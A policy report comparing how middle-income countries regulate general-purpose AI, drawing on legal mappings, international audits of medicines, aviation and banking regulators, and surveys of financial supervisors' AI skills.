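Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature since 2023. In *The Rise of AI Authorities*, Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026) describe the main institutional choice in Brazil and Chile as whether to extend the data protection authority's work to AI or create a specialised agency. They expect local budgets and capacity to reshape whatever Latin American countries borrow from Europe.

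India has twenty provisions in nine documents, but only one is binding. That provision requires online platforms to report certain illegal material, and a platform that fails to act loses its legal protection for what its users post. The central bank's committee has also recommended outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The bank could turn those recommendations into instructions to the firms it licenses without waiting for parliament, so India is closer to the UAE's arrangement than its one binding provision suggests.

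Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would impose demanding duties on providers. Kenya also has a strategy that promises a channel for reporting incidents, but the government has not yet set it up. Nigeria's only document, a bill on the digital economy, does not ban any use of AI or require incident reporting. Peru has a binding criminal law but nothing on the other three subjects. South Africa has nothing on any of the four subjects, since the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

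### The same countries in a wider index

In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) single out Peru for a 2025 decree that creates binding duties in 13 of their 17 policy areas, the widest coverage of any developing country. The decree requires a human rights assessment before anyone uses AI in high-risk fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For the index, researchers in 135 countries looked for AI policies and for signs that governments were carrying them out, from November 2023 to September 2025.

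Schwab and colleagues nevertheless recorded no duty in Peru to assess risk or test models, probably because the decree regulates AI by its use and not by the kind of model, and so did not meet their criteria. That distinction would matter little to a Peruvian regulator dealing with a biased recruitment tool. The index is therefore the better guide to how Peru oversees uses of AI, while the mapping is better for oversight of models, because the decree gives nobody a duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models.

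The index scores countries out of 100. Policies and government action on them make up 60% of the score, the work of civil society groups 10%, and general conditions such as the rule of law, consumer protection and the quality of public services 30%. A country loses points if its government uses AI in ways that seriously threaten rights.

| Country | Rules in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping | Index score | Score for AI policy | Score for general conditions |
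|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18 binding provisions | 63 | 69 | 72 |
| Peru | A binding criminal law | 50 | 48 | 63 |
| Nigeria | One bill | 46 | 51 | 42 |
| India | 20 provisions, one of them binding | 42 | 40 | 55 |
| Kenya | A strategy, a code and a bill | 40 | 38 | 53 |
| South Africa | None | 30 | 11 | 63 |

Nigeria scores far higher than South Africa overall because it has written more about AI, but South Africa scores far higher on general conditions, which are probably a better guide to whether a regulator could enforce a rule. A government looking only at the overall score might conclude that South Africa should catch up by publishing policies. The general conditions are also a rough measure, because they describe the whole state rather than its bank supervisor or medicines authority.

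Of the index's cases of a policy covering an area of AI, 78% are non-binding in developing countries, compared with 42% in developed countries. This developing group includes rich states such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia, so the figure is not specific to middle-income countries. Some binding rules exist, often in data laws rather than AI laws. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest decisions made entirely by machines, and the Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 digital code lets them object to such decisions before a regulator or a court. An existing regulator can use these powers against a bank or an employer, whatever model the firm has bought.

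Adams and colleagues also checked whether governments were acting on their AI policies, and found some evidence of this in 45% of cases in developing countries. This measure is generous because a workshop counts as evidence. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to carry out their policies, while only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies and 22 had systems to monitor results.

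### What the texts cannot show

Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill, so two regulators with the same powers look the same in their data even if one has far more inspectors. They also do not know whether firms send the reports that the rules require or whether anyone reads them.

A regulator's influence can be greater or less than its formal powers suggest. In Japan, government guidance has more force than it appears to have on paper. An expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The EU's AI Office may have less influence than its strong powers suggest because, according to one analysis the researchers cite, it has too few resources for its job.

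The small number of published audits gives some idea of the gap between rules and practice. Over ten years, *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published, independent audits and assessments of AI systems already in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Other researchers have listed 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The Inter-American Development Bank, not a health regulator, commissioned the best-documented audit. It examined Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse and that had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021.

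These figures leave out unpublished audits, including two that Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, carried out for governments or other clients. They also mostly concern systems built for one purpose, not general-purpose models. As an auditor, Eticas has an interest in its main conclusion, that funders should make audits a condition of their money. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditors are scarce because nobody has to hire one, and that skills would follow if somebody did. If they are right, a central bank with no AI specialists could help build auditing skills by requiring banks to pay for outside audits. It would need enough knowledge to recognise a bad audit, and in the first years most of the auditors would probably be foreign.

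Older laws can also cover AI uses that AI-specific rules do not. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups brought a constitutional challenge against the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives. A court ordered a technical examination, which showed in 2022 that officials had used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. The court declared the system unconstitutional in a case that did not depend on an AI law, although the system was not a general-purpose model.

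## Outside assessments of health, transport and finance regulators

Laws show what a regulator may do, but not whether it has the inspectors, money and independence to do it. International auditors have checked this for decades in medicines, aviation and banking. They did not set out to test skill with AI, but their scores show which regulators already do their ordinary work well and which parts of that work regulators struggle with.

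### Medicines: the weakest function sets the level

The World Health Organization (WHO) rates medicines regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool. The tool covers the work common to all medical products, such as approving them, licensing firms, inspecting factories and following up reports of side effects. In the manual for the tool, WHO (2023) defines four maturity levels:

| Level | Meaning | Countries, August 2026 |
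|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | Not on WHO's public list |
| 2 | The system performs part of the essential work | Not on WHO's public list |
| 3 | Stable, well-functioning and integrated system | 17 |
| 4 | Advanced performance and continuous improvement | 4 |

Assessors split each kind of work into specific requirements and score the regulator on each one. A regulator scores zero if it has nothing in place, a quarter if it has started, three-quarters if it has met the requirement only recently, and full marks only if it has met it consistently over time. This is a much stricter test than the one in the responsible AI index, where workshops counted as evidence.

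To reach level 3, a regulator needs full marks on every requirement for levels 1 and 2 and on 90% of those for level 3, with a plan to meet the rest within a year. The requirements for the regulatory system as a whole include 27 at level 3, so a regulator can reach that level while still working on two of them. The weakest function sets the overall level, so an excellent laboratory cannot make up for a failure to follow up side effects.

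Assessors also check whether the regulator is independent of the firms it regulates and of whoever buys medicines for the state. A health ministry that buys a triage tool for public hospitals and also decides whether the tool is safe would have the same conflict of interest. Assessors judge independence mainly from organisation charts and mission documents, which may reveal little about hidden pressure on the regulator.

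The counts in the table combine several announcements. WHO's *2025 annual report* (2026) puts 19 countries at level 3 or 4 in December 2025. WHO (2026) announced in April that Kazakhstan had reached level 3, and Mozambique followed in August, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. Zimbabwe moved from level 3 to level 4 in July. Sathguru's *Regulatory Spotlight*, a consultancy's account of that promotion, lists the other three level 4 countries as Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. If no country has lost its rating, Kazakhstan and Mozambique bring the total to 21.

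Fifteen of the 21 have been middle-income in recent years: China, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tanzania, Thailand, Türkiye, Viet Nam and Zimbabwe. Ethiopia, Mozambique and Rwanda, which the World Bank has long classed as low-income, are also at level 3.

Many of these ratings cover only some products. South Africa's covers vaccines, as its regulator, SAHPRA (2026), said when WHO renewed the rating in August. WHO also lists Viet Nam's regulator for vaccines only.

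A country's absence from the list is also weak evidence that its regulator is poor, because many regulators have never had a formal assessment and self-assessments do not lead to a place on the list. In WHO's African region, 45 of 47 national regulators had assessed themselves by August 2025, but WHO had formally assessed only 15 (WHO, 2025).

### Medical devices are a separate test

A triage tool is a medical device, and WHO has only just begun to benchmark device regulation. WHO (2026) reported a formal assessment of Singapore in February 2026, after assisted self-assessments in Senegal and Bhutan the previous autumn. WHO says Singapore then became the first country to reach the top level for devices. According to a WHO draft policy, the World Health Assembly named devices among the least developed areas of regulation in 2014.

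In July 2026 WHO (2026) published a provisional list of 12 medical device regulators that others can rely on. Brazil and China are the only middle-income countries on it. WHO based the list on authorities it already recognised and on membership of an international regulators' forum, without a new test of performance. Most middle-income countries therefore have no outside score for device regulation, the part of health regulation closest to AI.

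Even a full set of device scores would be weak evidence of the skill of individual staff, because assessors do not generally test them directly. They judge competence from the regulator's output, or sometimes by watching an inspection.

Zimbabwe shows that even the top rating covers only part of what oversight requires. Manyasi (2026), in *What China's biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe*, notes the regulator's promotion to level 4 alongside persistent shortages of health workers. The health service has authorised 14,069 extra posts to fill gaps among specialist doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory scientists. Even a strong regulator can act only on problems it learns about, and reports of a faulty triage tool would have to come from these understaffed hospitals, where an overworked nurse may never notice that the tool put the wrong patient first, let alone report it.

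WHO does not expect every country to reach level 3 in everything. It advises states with few resources to concentrate on approving products, licensing firms, tracking harm and checking what is on sale, and to rely on stronger regulators for much of the rest. The same approach would suit AI in health, since a small regulator can record which tools its hospitals use, and what goes wrong with them, before it has the capacity to test any model.

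### Aviation: good rules, weak follow-up

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits states rather than airlines. Its auditors assess whether a state has put eight critical elements of safety oversight into effect, which ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* describes as the basis of the programme. The elements are:

1. aviation legislation
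2. detailed operating regulations
3. a state system with defined functions
4. qualified technical personnel
5. technical guidance and tools
6. licensing, certification and approval
7. surveillance
8. resolution of safety issues

Auditors ask a long list of questions, each tied to one element. A state's effective-implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

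The global average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. For the 2022–2024 audits, ICAO also published averages for the three weakest elements:

| 2022–2024 audits | Average score |
|---|---|
| All elements | 68.67% |
| Qualified technical personnel | 63.21% |
| Surveillance | 63.07% |
| Resolution of safety issues | 57.14% |

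The other five elements, including legislation and regulations, all scored higher. States find it easier to write aviation rules than to employ enough inspectors, send them out and make sure the problems they find get fixed. AI oversight would add work in all three areas. In the faulty-update case, a transport inspector had to notice the problem, take a bus out of service and get the cause repaired.

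An average can hide a serious weakness. Under ICAO's method, a state with excellent laws and almost no follow-up could score 80% overall, whereas under WHO's method the same weakness would lower its overall level. ICAO's scores for individual elements are therefore more useful than the total for a government deciding which regulator could take on AI. ICAO's public results page, *Safety Audit Results*, breaks down each state's score by technical area, such as airworthiness, rather than by the eight elements.

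Follow-up is slow in the audit programme too. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports 20 audit activities and 2,862 findings in 2025. States closed 985 findings that year, roughly one for every three new ones, though some of the closed findings may date from earlier audits.

Some scores are also old. ICAO has collected results from 187 states since 1999, and its audit managers are considering whether results should expire after a set number of years. A score from 2012 could be out of date if, for example, the regulator's best inspectors have since left to work for an airline.

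ICAO has also tried to look beyond paperwork. In August 2026 its auditors began asking new questions about how states check airlines' safety management, the process by which an airline finds and controls its own risks. ICAO had first trained more than 110 auditors to tell processes that people use from those that exist only on paper, the kind of mimicry that Pritchett and colleagues described.

### Road transport has no comparable audit

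No international body audits and scores road transport regulators the way ICAO does aviation authorities. This gap is large because buses, lorries and taxis carry far more people than aircraft in most middle-income countries. The dispatch system in the faulty-update case would fall under a regulator that no outside body has assessed.

The aviation score is a poor substitute for an assessment of road transport regulators. Aviation usually has its own authority, and foreign governments can restrict a country's airlines if its oversight is bad, which gives finance ministers a reason to pay for inspectors. Foreign governments have no similar power over a country's domestic bus services.

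The available evidence on road regulators is indirect. WHO's 2023 report on road safety estimated 1.19 million deaths worldwide in 2021, about nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries. It found that only six countries had laws that met WHO best practice on all five main risks: speeding, drink-driving, and failure to use helmets, seat belts or child restraints. Deaths depend on roads, vehicles and hospitals as well as regulators, so these figures do not measure how well any particular authority performs.

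Counting deaths is closer to a regulator's work. India's police recorded about 154,000 road deaths in 2021, while WHO estimated about 217,000. Part of the difference comes from methods, but a system that may miss more than a quarter of road deaths is unlikely to detect a pattern in late or wrongly dispatched buses.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has reviewed road safety management in a few countries outside Europe, including Cameroon, Uganda and Viet Nam. These reviews make recommendations but do not give scores that can be compared across countries. Better evidence may come from the African Road Safety Charter, which took effect in March 2026 and commits its members to having a lead road safety agency and a crash database.

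### Banking: independence and resources in one grade

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets out 29 Core Principles for supervising banks and last revised them in 2024. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against them in the Financial Sector Assessment Program, a periodic check of a country's financial system. Assessors give each principle one of four grades:

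| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Meets all essential criteria without significant deficiencies |
| Largely compliant | Only minor shortcomings |
| Materially non-compliant | Severe shortcomings, even where formal rules exist |
| Non-compliant | No substantive implementation |

The third grade matters most for lower-capacity states, because good laws cannot protect a supervisor from it if practice is weak.

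Principle 2 covers the supervisor's independence, accountability, resources and legal protection. Under it, a government should be able to remove the head of the supervisor only for reasons set out in law, and should not use the supervisor's budget to control its decisions. The supervisor should have enough skilled staff, pay that can attract and keep them, money for training and technology, and the ability to hire outside experts.

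The same principle requires supervisors to regularly review the skills they have and will soon need, and to fill the gaps. This requirement comes closer to covering AI than anything else in the three audits. Under the current standard, an assessor could ask a central bank how many of its examiners understand the AI that its banks are buying.

Because Principle 2 combines several subjects, its grade can be hard to interpret. One supervisor could be graded materially non-compliant because the finance minister overrules it, and another because it cannot pay its staff. More money for AI specialists would help the second far more than the first. The written assessment usually gives the reasons for the grade, but governments can decline to publish it. Assessments are also years apart, and many recent ones examine selected topics without grading all 29 principles.

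Bank supervisors often have an advantage over other regulators because many are part of a central bank, which earns its own income and can often set its own staff's pay. A health or transport regulator may depend on a ministry for both.

### Three countries, three audits

Brazil, India and Thailand have each had all three kinds of outside assessment, at least in part:

| Country | Health (WHO) | Aviation (ICAO) | Banking (IMF and World Bank) |
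|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | On the provisional device list, with no published maturity level | Above 90% | Strong supervision in 2018, but independence not yet protected by law |
| India | Level 3 for vaccines | 57% in 2018, 85% in 2022 | In 2017, limited power over state-owned banks |
| Thailand | Level 3 for vaccines | Public safety warning from 2015 to 2017 | Strong supervision in 2019, but too much involvement by the finance ministry |

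The assessments have different dates and use scales that cannot be converted into one another, so the table cannot be used to rank the countries. It does show that a state can do well at one kind of regulation while failing at another.

Thailand is the clearest case of regulators in one country differing in reputation. In 2015 ICAO publicly warned that the country had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them, and Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand's bank supervisor had a good reputation throughout. Anyone using a national index to judge whether Thailand could regulate a new technology would have missed this difference.

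Thailand responded in late 2015 by replacing its aviation department with a separate authority, which brought in British specialists to help recertify the airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top safety rating until 2025. The new authority had a precise international standard to meet, outside experts who already knew it, and heavy commercial pressure to succeed. A new AI agency would probably have none of these, because there is no comparable agreed standard for overseeing AI.

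India's aviation score rose by 28 points in four years, so a weak regulator can improve quickly. Yet in 2025 a parliamentary committee reported that the aviation regulator had filled only 553 of its 1,063 posts, so despite its high score it had no spare staff to assign to AI.

India's health rating is equally limited. Level 3 for vaccines is weak evidence of how well the rest of the medicines system is regulated, since state governments license most drug factories. In 2025 a contaminated cough syrup killed at least 20 children, most of them in Madhya Pradesh. A triage tool would fall under the device rules, which differ from those for vaccines and other medicines.

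The IMF and the World Bank found in 2017 that India's central bank could not remove the directors or managers of government-owned banks, which then held most of the country's deposits. If one of those banks had ignored an instruction about its AI supplier, the central bank would have had fewer ways to enforce it than at a private bank. Brazil's central bank had a different weakness, because its independence rested mostly on custom until a 2021 law gave its governor and directors fixed terms.

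These differences are a reason not to treat sector regulators as a single option. A government could reasonably let its central bank start supervising AI in banks this year while its road regulator first develops a system for counting crashes.

### Whether software rules fit a general-purpose model

Health, transport and finance regulators already have some rules for software. Most of these rules apply to products with a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no specific purpose.

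In health, the key concept is software as a medical device, which is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, issued a rule for such software in 2022 that excludes wellness apps and hospital administration software. India has treated medical software as a device since 2020, and its regulator published draft guidance on it in October 2025.

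Whether medical device rules apply depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose for the product. A company that sells a triage tool built on a general-purpose model must seek approval for the tool. The model's provider usually does not need approval, because it sells the model for general use and may tell users not to rely on it for medical advice. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into an ordinary chatbot, there may be no device manufacturer to regulate. The health regulator would then have to act through the hospital's licence, or the medical council through the doctor's.

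A second problem is that regulators can assign a risk class to each product that uses a general-purpose model, but there is no single class for the model itself. Regulators commonly classify medical software by how ill the patient is and how much the decision depends on the software. The same model could rank patients with chest pain, which is high-risk, and draft appointment letters, which may not count as medical at all.

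Updates are harder still, because device rules generally expect the manufacturer to control changes and tell the regulator about important ones. In the United States, manufacturers of AI devices can now submit a plan for future changes with the product, and the regulator approves both together. But a company that rents its model from a foreign provider cannot describe changes it does not control. It could use a fixed version, if the provider offers one, or run an open-weight model itself.

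IEC 62304, an older international standard for medical device software, may help with this. It covers "software of unknown provenance", components that the manufacturer did not develop or has no proper records for. The manufacturer must identify each component's supplier and version and review the faults that the supplier publishes. A health regulator that applies the standard could therefore ask every maker of a triage tool which model it uses, without a new AI law. The answer would have supplied the information missing from the clinic's incident report. The standard would work less well for finding the fault, because AI providers rarely publish faults as specific as a model ignoring the end of long messages in two languages.

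Vehicle rules are narrower. A United Nations regulation adopted in 2020 requires carmakers to manage software updates and identify the approved software in each vehicle. Countries choose whether to apply it, and India has drafted a similar standard. Such rules would cover a model built into a car's approved systems, but not a bus company's dispatch system.

A general-purpose model would probably fail certification for critical functions in aircraft. The usual standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace the code to written requirements and test it against them, which nobody can do for a model whose behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters. Most middle-income states accept the approval of the country where an aircraft was designed, so their regulators have little experience of certifying flight software. Brazil, home of the aircraft maker Embraer, is an exception.

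An airline is more likely to use a general-purpose model on the ground than in flight, for example to summarise maintenance notes. Safety management suits such uses better than software certification because it requires an airline to assess the risks of important changes to its operations. An inspector can ask whether the airline did this before introducing the model, and ICAO's new audit questions give states a reason to check.

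Banking rules fit general-purpose AI best, because they cover a bank's dependence on a supplier, with little regard to what the supplier's product is for. Brazilian banks have had to notify the central bank of important cloud and data-processing contracts since before general-purpose models were common. India's central bank issued directions on outsourced technology in 2023. Contracts for AI services will often fall under such rules.

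| Field | What brings software under the rules | Model on its own | Product built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A stated medical purpose | Usually outside | Covered if its purpose is medical |
| Vehicles | Being part of an approved vehicle system | Outside | Covered only inside the vehicle |
| Aircraft | Being part of a certified aircraft | Outside | Covered, but unlikely to pass for critical functions |
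| Banking | A bank's reliance on an outside supplier | Reached through the bank's contract | Covered through the bank |

In a typical middle-income country, these rules reach the provider only through a manufacturer, an airline or a bank that needs the regulator's permission. None of them lets the regulator order the provider to change its model.

### How far a good score predicts skill with AI

The best reason to expect a highly rated regulator to cope with AI is that much of the work is the same. A medicines regulator at level 3 already collects reports of harm, compares them, inspects firms and removes dangerous products. It could do the same for a triage tool that misses chest pain, even if none of its staff could explain why the model failed.

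The legal mapping, however, suggests that a good score for vaccines, at least, does not by itself lead to action on AI. India, Nigeria and South Africa all have medicines regulators at level 3 for at least some products, yet no health regulator in any of them has issued an enforceable rule specific to general-purpose AI. All eight health provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are from Singapore, the first country to reach the top level for devices. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and a regulator can have skills without writing rules.

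Low scores are probably more informative than high ones. A regulator that cannot inspect factories or resolve its existing safety findings has no obvious way to supervise AI in the same firms. A high score does not show that anyone on the staff can examine an AI model, and no auditor has checked this. Surveys of regulators' AI skills are therefore needed alongside the audits.

Audits also influence which skills regulators acquire. In 2025 WHO worked with 33 partner organisations and observers that support medicines regulators, and investment exceeded $125 million across 38 countries. Much of that support follows plans that WHO and the regulator draw up from the benchmarking results. If assessors do not ask about AI, a regulator that wants a better rating has little reason to spend scarce money on it.

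WHO could add a few AI questions to its device benchmark, such as whether the regulator knows which approved products contain a general-purpose model. This would cost less than a new audit and would put AI into the plans that donors already fund. But WHO's capacity is strained, since the department that runs the benchmarking lost 35 experienced staff in 2025. More questions would also burden regulators that still lack basic functions, so it would make sense to ask only those already at level 3.

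## What regulators and firms say about their AI skills

International auditors do not test what regulators know about AI, so most evidence of regulators' AI skills is self-reported. Financial regulators have answered the most detailed surveys.

### Twenty-seven financial authorities

In 2025 South Africa, then chair of the G20 group of large economies, asked the World Bank to study how financial supervisors in emerging and developing economies use AI. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), draws on a survey of 27 authorities, 17 of them African, and interviews with several. Most are central banks, including those of Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The annex lists the authorities that took part but not any that declined, so the sample may lean towards those already interested in AI.

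The report gives most results as percentages, but each of the 27 authorities accounts for almost four percentage points, so counts are easier to interpret. Thirteen said they lacked the systems, resources and processes to track how financial firms use AI and what effects it has, and none strongly agreed that they had them. The shortage looks worse in Africa (nine of 17 authorities) than elsewhere (four of ten), but one more authority reporting it outside Africa would have almost closed the gap.

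Eighteen of the 27 authorities, 12 of the 17 in Africa and six of the ten elsewhere, listed a lack of skills among their five biggest barriers to using AI in their own work. Eighteen also listed data privacy and security, including nine of the ten authorities outside Africa but only nine of the 17 in Africa. The authorities outside Africa have generally adopted more AI, and they may have run into problems with confidential data sooner.

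Many authorities also keep their information in spreadsheets, PDFs and separate databases. Complaints data are often especially messy because they come from many sources in no common format. A central bank would have to search data like these to find fraud reports that an AI assistant had filed under the wrong heading.

Twenty authorities said their staff already used generative AI, mostly for drafting and summarising, but only seven had a formal policy on staff use of AI. Most of the others expected to write one within a year.

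The authorities understood some risks to consumers better than others. Sixteen rated AI-related fraud and scams as a high risk. About a quarter or more could not rate the risks of bias, unexplained decisions and manipulation. They were surer about chatbots that give customers wrong information, which 17 rated as at least a medium risk. Boeddu and colleagues suggest that some regulators recognise this problem because they have built chatbots themselves.

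### Why regulators prefer the rules they have

Only 11 of the 27 authorities had taken specific measures on AI risks to consumers or planned to within a year. Most intended to rely on general consumer protection rules, some because they thought the rules already covered AI and others because they wanted to learn more before writing new ones.

The first reason supports the case for existing regulators, but the second shows only that those regulators are undecided. One African authority knew that firms were using AI heavily in underwriting (deciding whom to insure or lend to, and at what price) and that customers had complained. It had not yet worked out what to do, though its existing rules may well have applied.

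Since 2017, South Africa has required firms that give automated financial advice to employ competent people and to monitor, review and test their algorithms. This rule needs no change to cover an adviser built on a general-purpose model, but a supervisor enforcing it would have to judge whether a firm's tests were any good.

The country's Financial Sector Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, described itself as a small team overseeing thousands of firms. It was responding to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The authority warned that flexible guidance can become voluntary in practice when regulators are stretched, because firms will choose the easiest parts. It asked the Board for a short list of practices that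 no firm could skip. It also said that a local regulator may have very little view of AI systems that companies build and host abroad.

Almost all the authorities in the World Bank survey said they needed to work with other domestic regulators, such as those for data protection and cybersecurity. This supports some form of coordination, but it is much weaker evidence for or against a dedicated AI agency, because the survey mainly covered what the authorities were doing themselves.

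### Three skills that surveys run together

A regulator can use AI tools in its own work, supervise firms that use AI, or test a general-purpose model. A regulator that is good at one of these may not be good at the others.

Brazil's central bank is strong at building its own tools. Since 2018 it has run about 40 trial projects, ten of which have become working tools. One of them, ADAM, can examine up to three million loans and flag those where a bank may have recognised too little of its expected losses. The staff who built ADAM could probably also question a bank about its credit-scoring model, which does a related job. They would be less familiar with a bank's complaints assistant, because it runs on a foreign provider's model that the central bank cannot inspect.

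Other tools need less skill. Thailand's central bank uses AI to analyse the minutes of banks' board meetings, according to *Regulating with AI* (2026), an article by Cenfri, a research organisation that works on financial regulation in Africa. Boeddu and colleagues found that authorities mostly buy their generative AI tools ready-made. Supervisors can use these products every day without learning how to test them.

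Cenfri argues that regulators should start with simple, low-risk tools anyway, because regulators that never use AI will lack the skills to oversee it. This is plausible, and the chatbot finding gives it some support. One authority in the World Bank study placed data scientists in its supervisory teams so that each group would learn from the other. This seems a more direct way to build the second skill than giving everyone a chatbot.

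The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a larger survey of regulators, financial firms and AI suppliers around the world, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Regulators lagged behind firms. Of the 130 regulators, 40% were still exploring AI and 2% had reached the most advanced stage, as reported in National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. Among financial firms, 40% had reached one of the top two stages. Those figures concern the first skill. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* is more useful for the second. It reports that only 24% of the authorities collected data on how firms were adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

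| Skill | Example | Survey evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools | A supervisor has a program search bank documents | Staff use generative AI at 20 of 27 authorities, but only three authorities use AI in core supervision |
| Supervising firms that use AI | An examiner asks a bank how it checks its complaints assistant | 13 of 27 authorities lack the means to follow firms' use of AI, and 24% of 130 collect data on it |
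| Testing a general-purpose model | A specialist runs the same messages through two versions of a model | Nine of 17 African authorities lack the expertise to assess AI tools that vendors offer them |

The evidence in the last row is indirect because it concerns assessing a product before buying it, which is easier than testing the underlying model. An authority that cannot assess products is unlikely to be able to test models.

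The Cambridge figure of 24% is lower than the World Bank's, where about half of the authorities did not say they lacked the means to monitor AI. The two surveys used different samples and asked different questions. The World Bank asked whether an authority's resources were sufficient, which is a matter of opinion, while the Cambridge researchers asked whether the authority did a particular thing.

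### What Indian firms can show an examiner

A supervisor with few AI specialists depends heavily on the records that firms keep. Between February and May 2025, the Reserve Bank of India surveyed 612 of the firms it supervises, which held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Its *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) found that only 127 of them (21%) were using or developing AI. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks used it, and many of the systems at larger banks simply followed fixed rules.

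The central bank also asked how the 127 firms kept watch over their systems:

| Practice | Share of the 127 firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for bias, mostly before launch | 35% | 44 |
| Watching for shifts in the data or the model's behaviour | 21% | 27 |
| Keeping audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Monitoring performance in real time | 14% | 18 |
| Carrying out regular audits | 14% | 18 |

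If an AI assistant at one of these banks started misfiling complaints after its provider updated the model, monitoring for shifts might reveal a sudden fall in the number of fraud reports. An audit log would let an examiner compare the assistant's decisions before and after the update. Most of the banks would have neither the monitoring nor the log, so even an examiner with excellent AI training might find nothing to examine. An examiner without that training could still order a bank to start keeping a log.

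Some of these firms may not need much monitoring, because a simple rule-based system does not change unless somebody rewrites it. The figures are more worrying for the AI that firms may use in future. In a second survey of 76 banks, finance companies and technology firms, 67% were exploring at least one use of generative AI. The central bank then spoke to technology chiefs at 55 of the 76 and found that most of these projects were small experiments, such as internal chatbots.

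Most firms in the second survey also wanted a regulatory framework for AI, whereas most authorities in the World Bank study were in no hurry to write new rules. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the Indian firms wanted guidance on matters such as data privacy, bias and the use of outside language models, and a central bank can issue such guidance under its existing powers.

### South Africa's missing banks

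South Africa's two main financial regulators ran a voluntary survey from October to December 2024. It drew about 2,100 responses, and 220 of those firms used AI. The results, which Hlophe and Mabetha (2025) set out in *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector*, show how much depends on who answers:

| Field | Firms in the country | Responses | Share of respondents using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
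| Banks | 67 | 21 | 52% |
| Pension funds | More than 5,000 | 22 | 14% |
| Lenders | About 315 | 102 | 8% |
| Insurance | 158 insurers, plus brokers | 744 | 8% |

Of the 21 banks that responded, 11 used AI. The true share was between 16%, if none of the 46 banks that did not respond used it, and 85%, if all of them did. The insurance figure is based on far more responses than there were insurers, so most must have come from brokers. The low rate of AI use therefore probably describes small brokerages better than large insurers.

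Of the 220 firms that used AI, 53% said a lack of talent or skills held them back, a higher share than for any other constraint except regulation. Indian firms also reported a shortage of AI talent. Regulators have to compete with these firms for staff.

### Pay, empty posts and people who leave

Regulators usually have less money to compete for technology staff. Some authorities told Boeddu and colleagues that low public salaries and a reputation for bureaucracy made hiring harder, though the study doesn't compare salaries. To compensate, some authorities emphasise the public value of the work or borrow specialists from other employers on secondment. Most of those interviewed rely mainly on training existing staff.

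Unfilled posts are only a rough measure of the shortage of AI skills, because the figures cover all staff. Brazil's central bank, like India's aviation regulator, is short of staff. In 2024 it had filled only about half of the 6,470 posts the law allows, yet it is one of the most active users of AI among the authorities in the World Bank study. The staff shortage may be part of the reason, since the bank supervises close to 1,900 institutions and finds its AI tools particularly useful for the lower-risk ones it cannot inspect often.

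Training adds to a regulator's AI skills only while the trained staff stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator trains four examiners in AI each year. If a quarter of its trained examiners leave every year, their number eventually settles at 16. If half leave, it settles at eight, and the regulator could double that number either by training twice as many people or by halving the rate at which they leave. For a small regulator, paying a handful of specialists more might cost less than continually training people who leave for other employers.

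### Health, transport and a richer comparison

In health, *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025) reports a survey by WHO's European office. Fifty of the region's 53 member states replied, including middle-income countries in the Balkans and Central Asia. Forty-three described legal uncertainty as a major barrier to using AI in health, and only four had rules on who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The high response rate makes these figures more reliable than the South African ones, but the answers came from governments and describe laws and plans more than the skills of device inspectors.

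No road transport regulator took part in any of these surveys, so a government should not assume that its road regulator would answer as its central bank did.

Britain's regulators are also unequally equipped for AI. In early 2024 the government asked its main regulators to publish their plans for AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported having about 60 AI specialists. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would handle many complaints about biased algorithms, said that its budget had been £17.1 million since 2016 and that this limited what it could do about AI.

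The UK government offered £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and tools. Split equally among a dozen regulators, that would be about £830,000 each, enough to pay for a small team for a few years. A parliamentary committee called the sum insufficient, and in January 2025 the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan still recommended more money for those skills.

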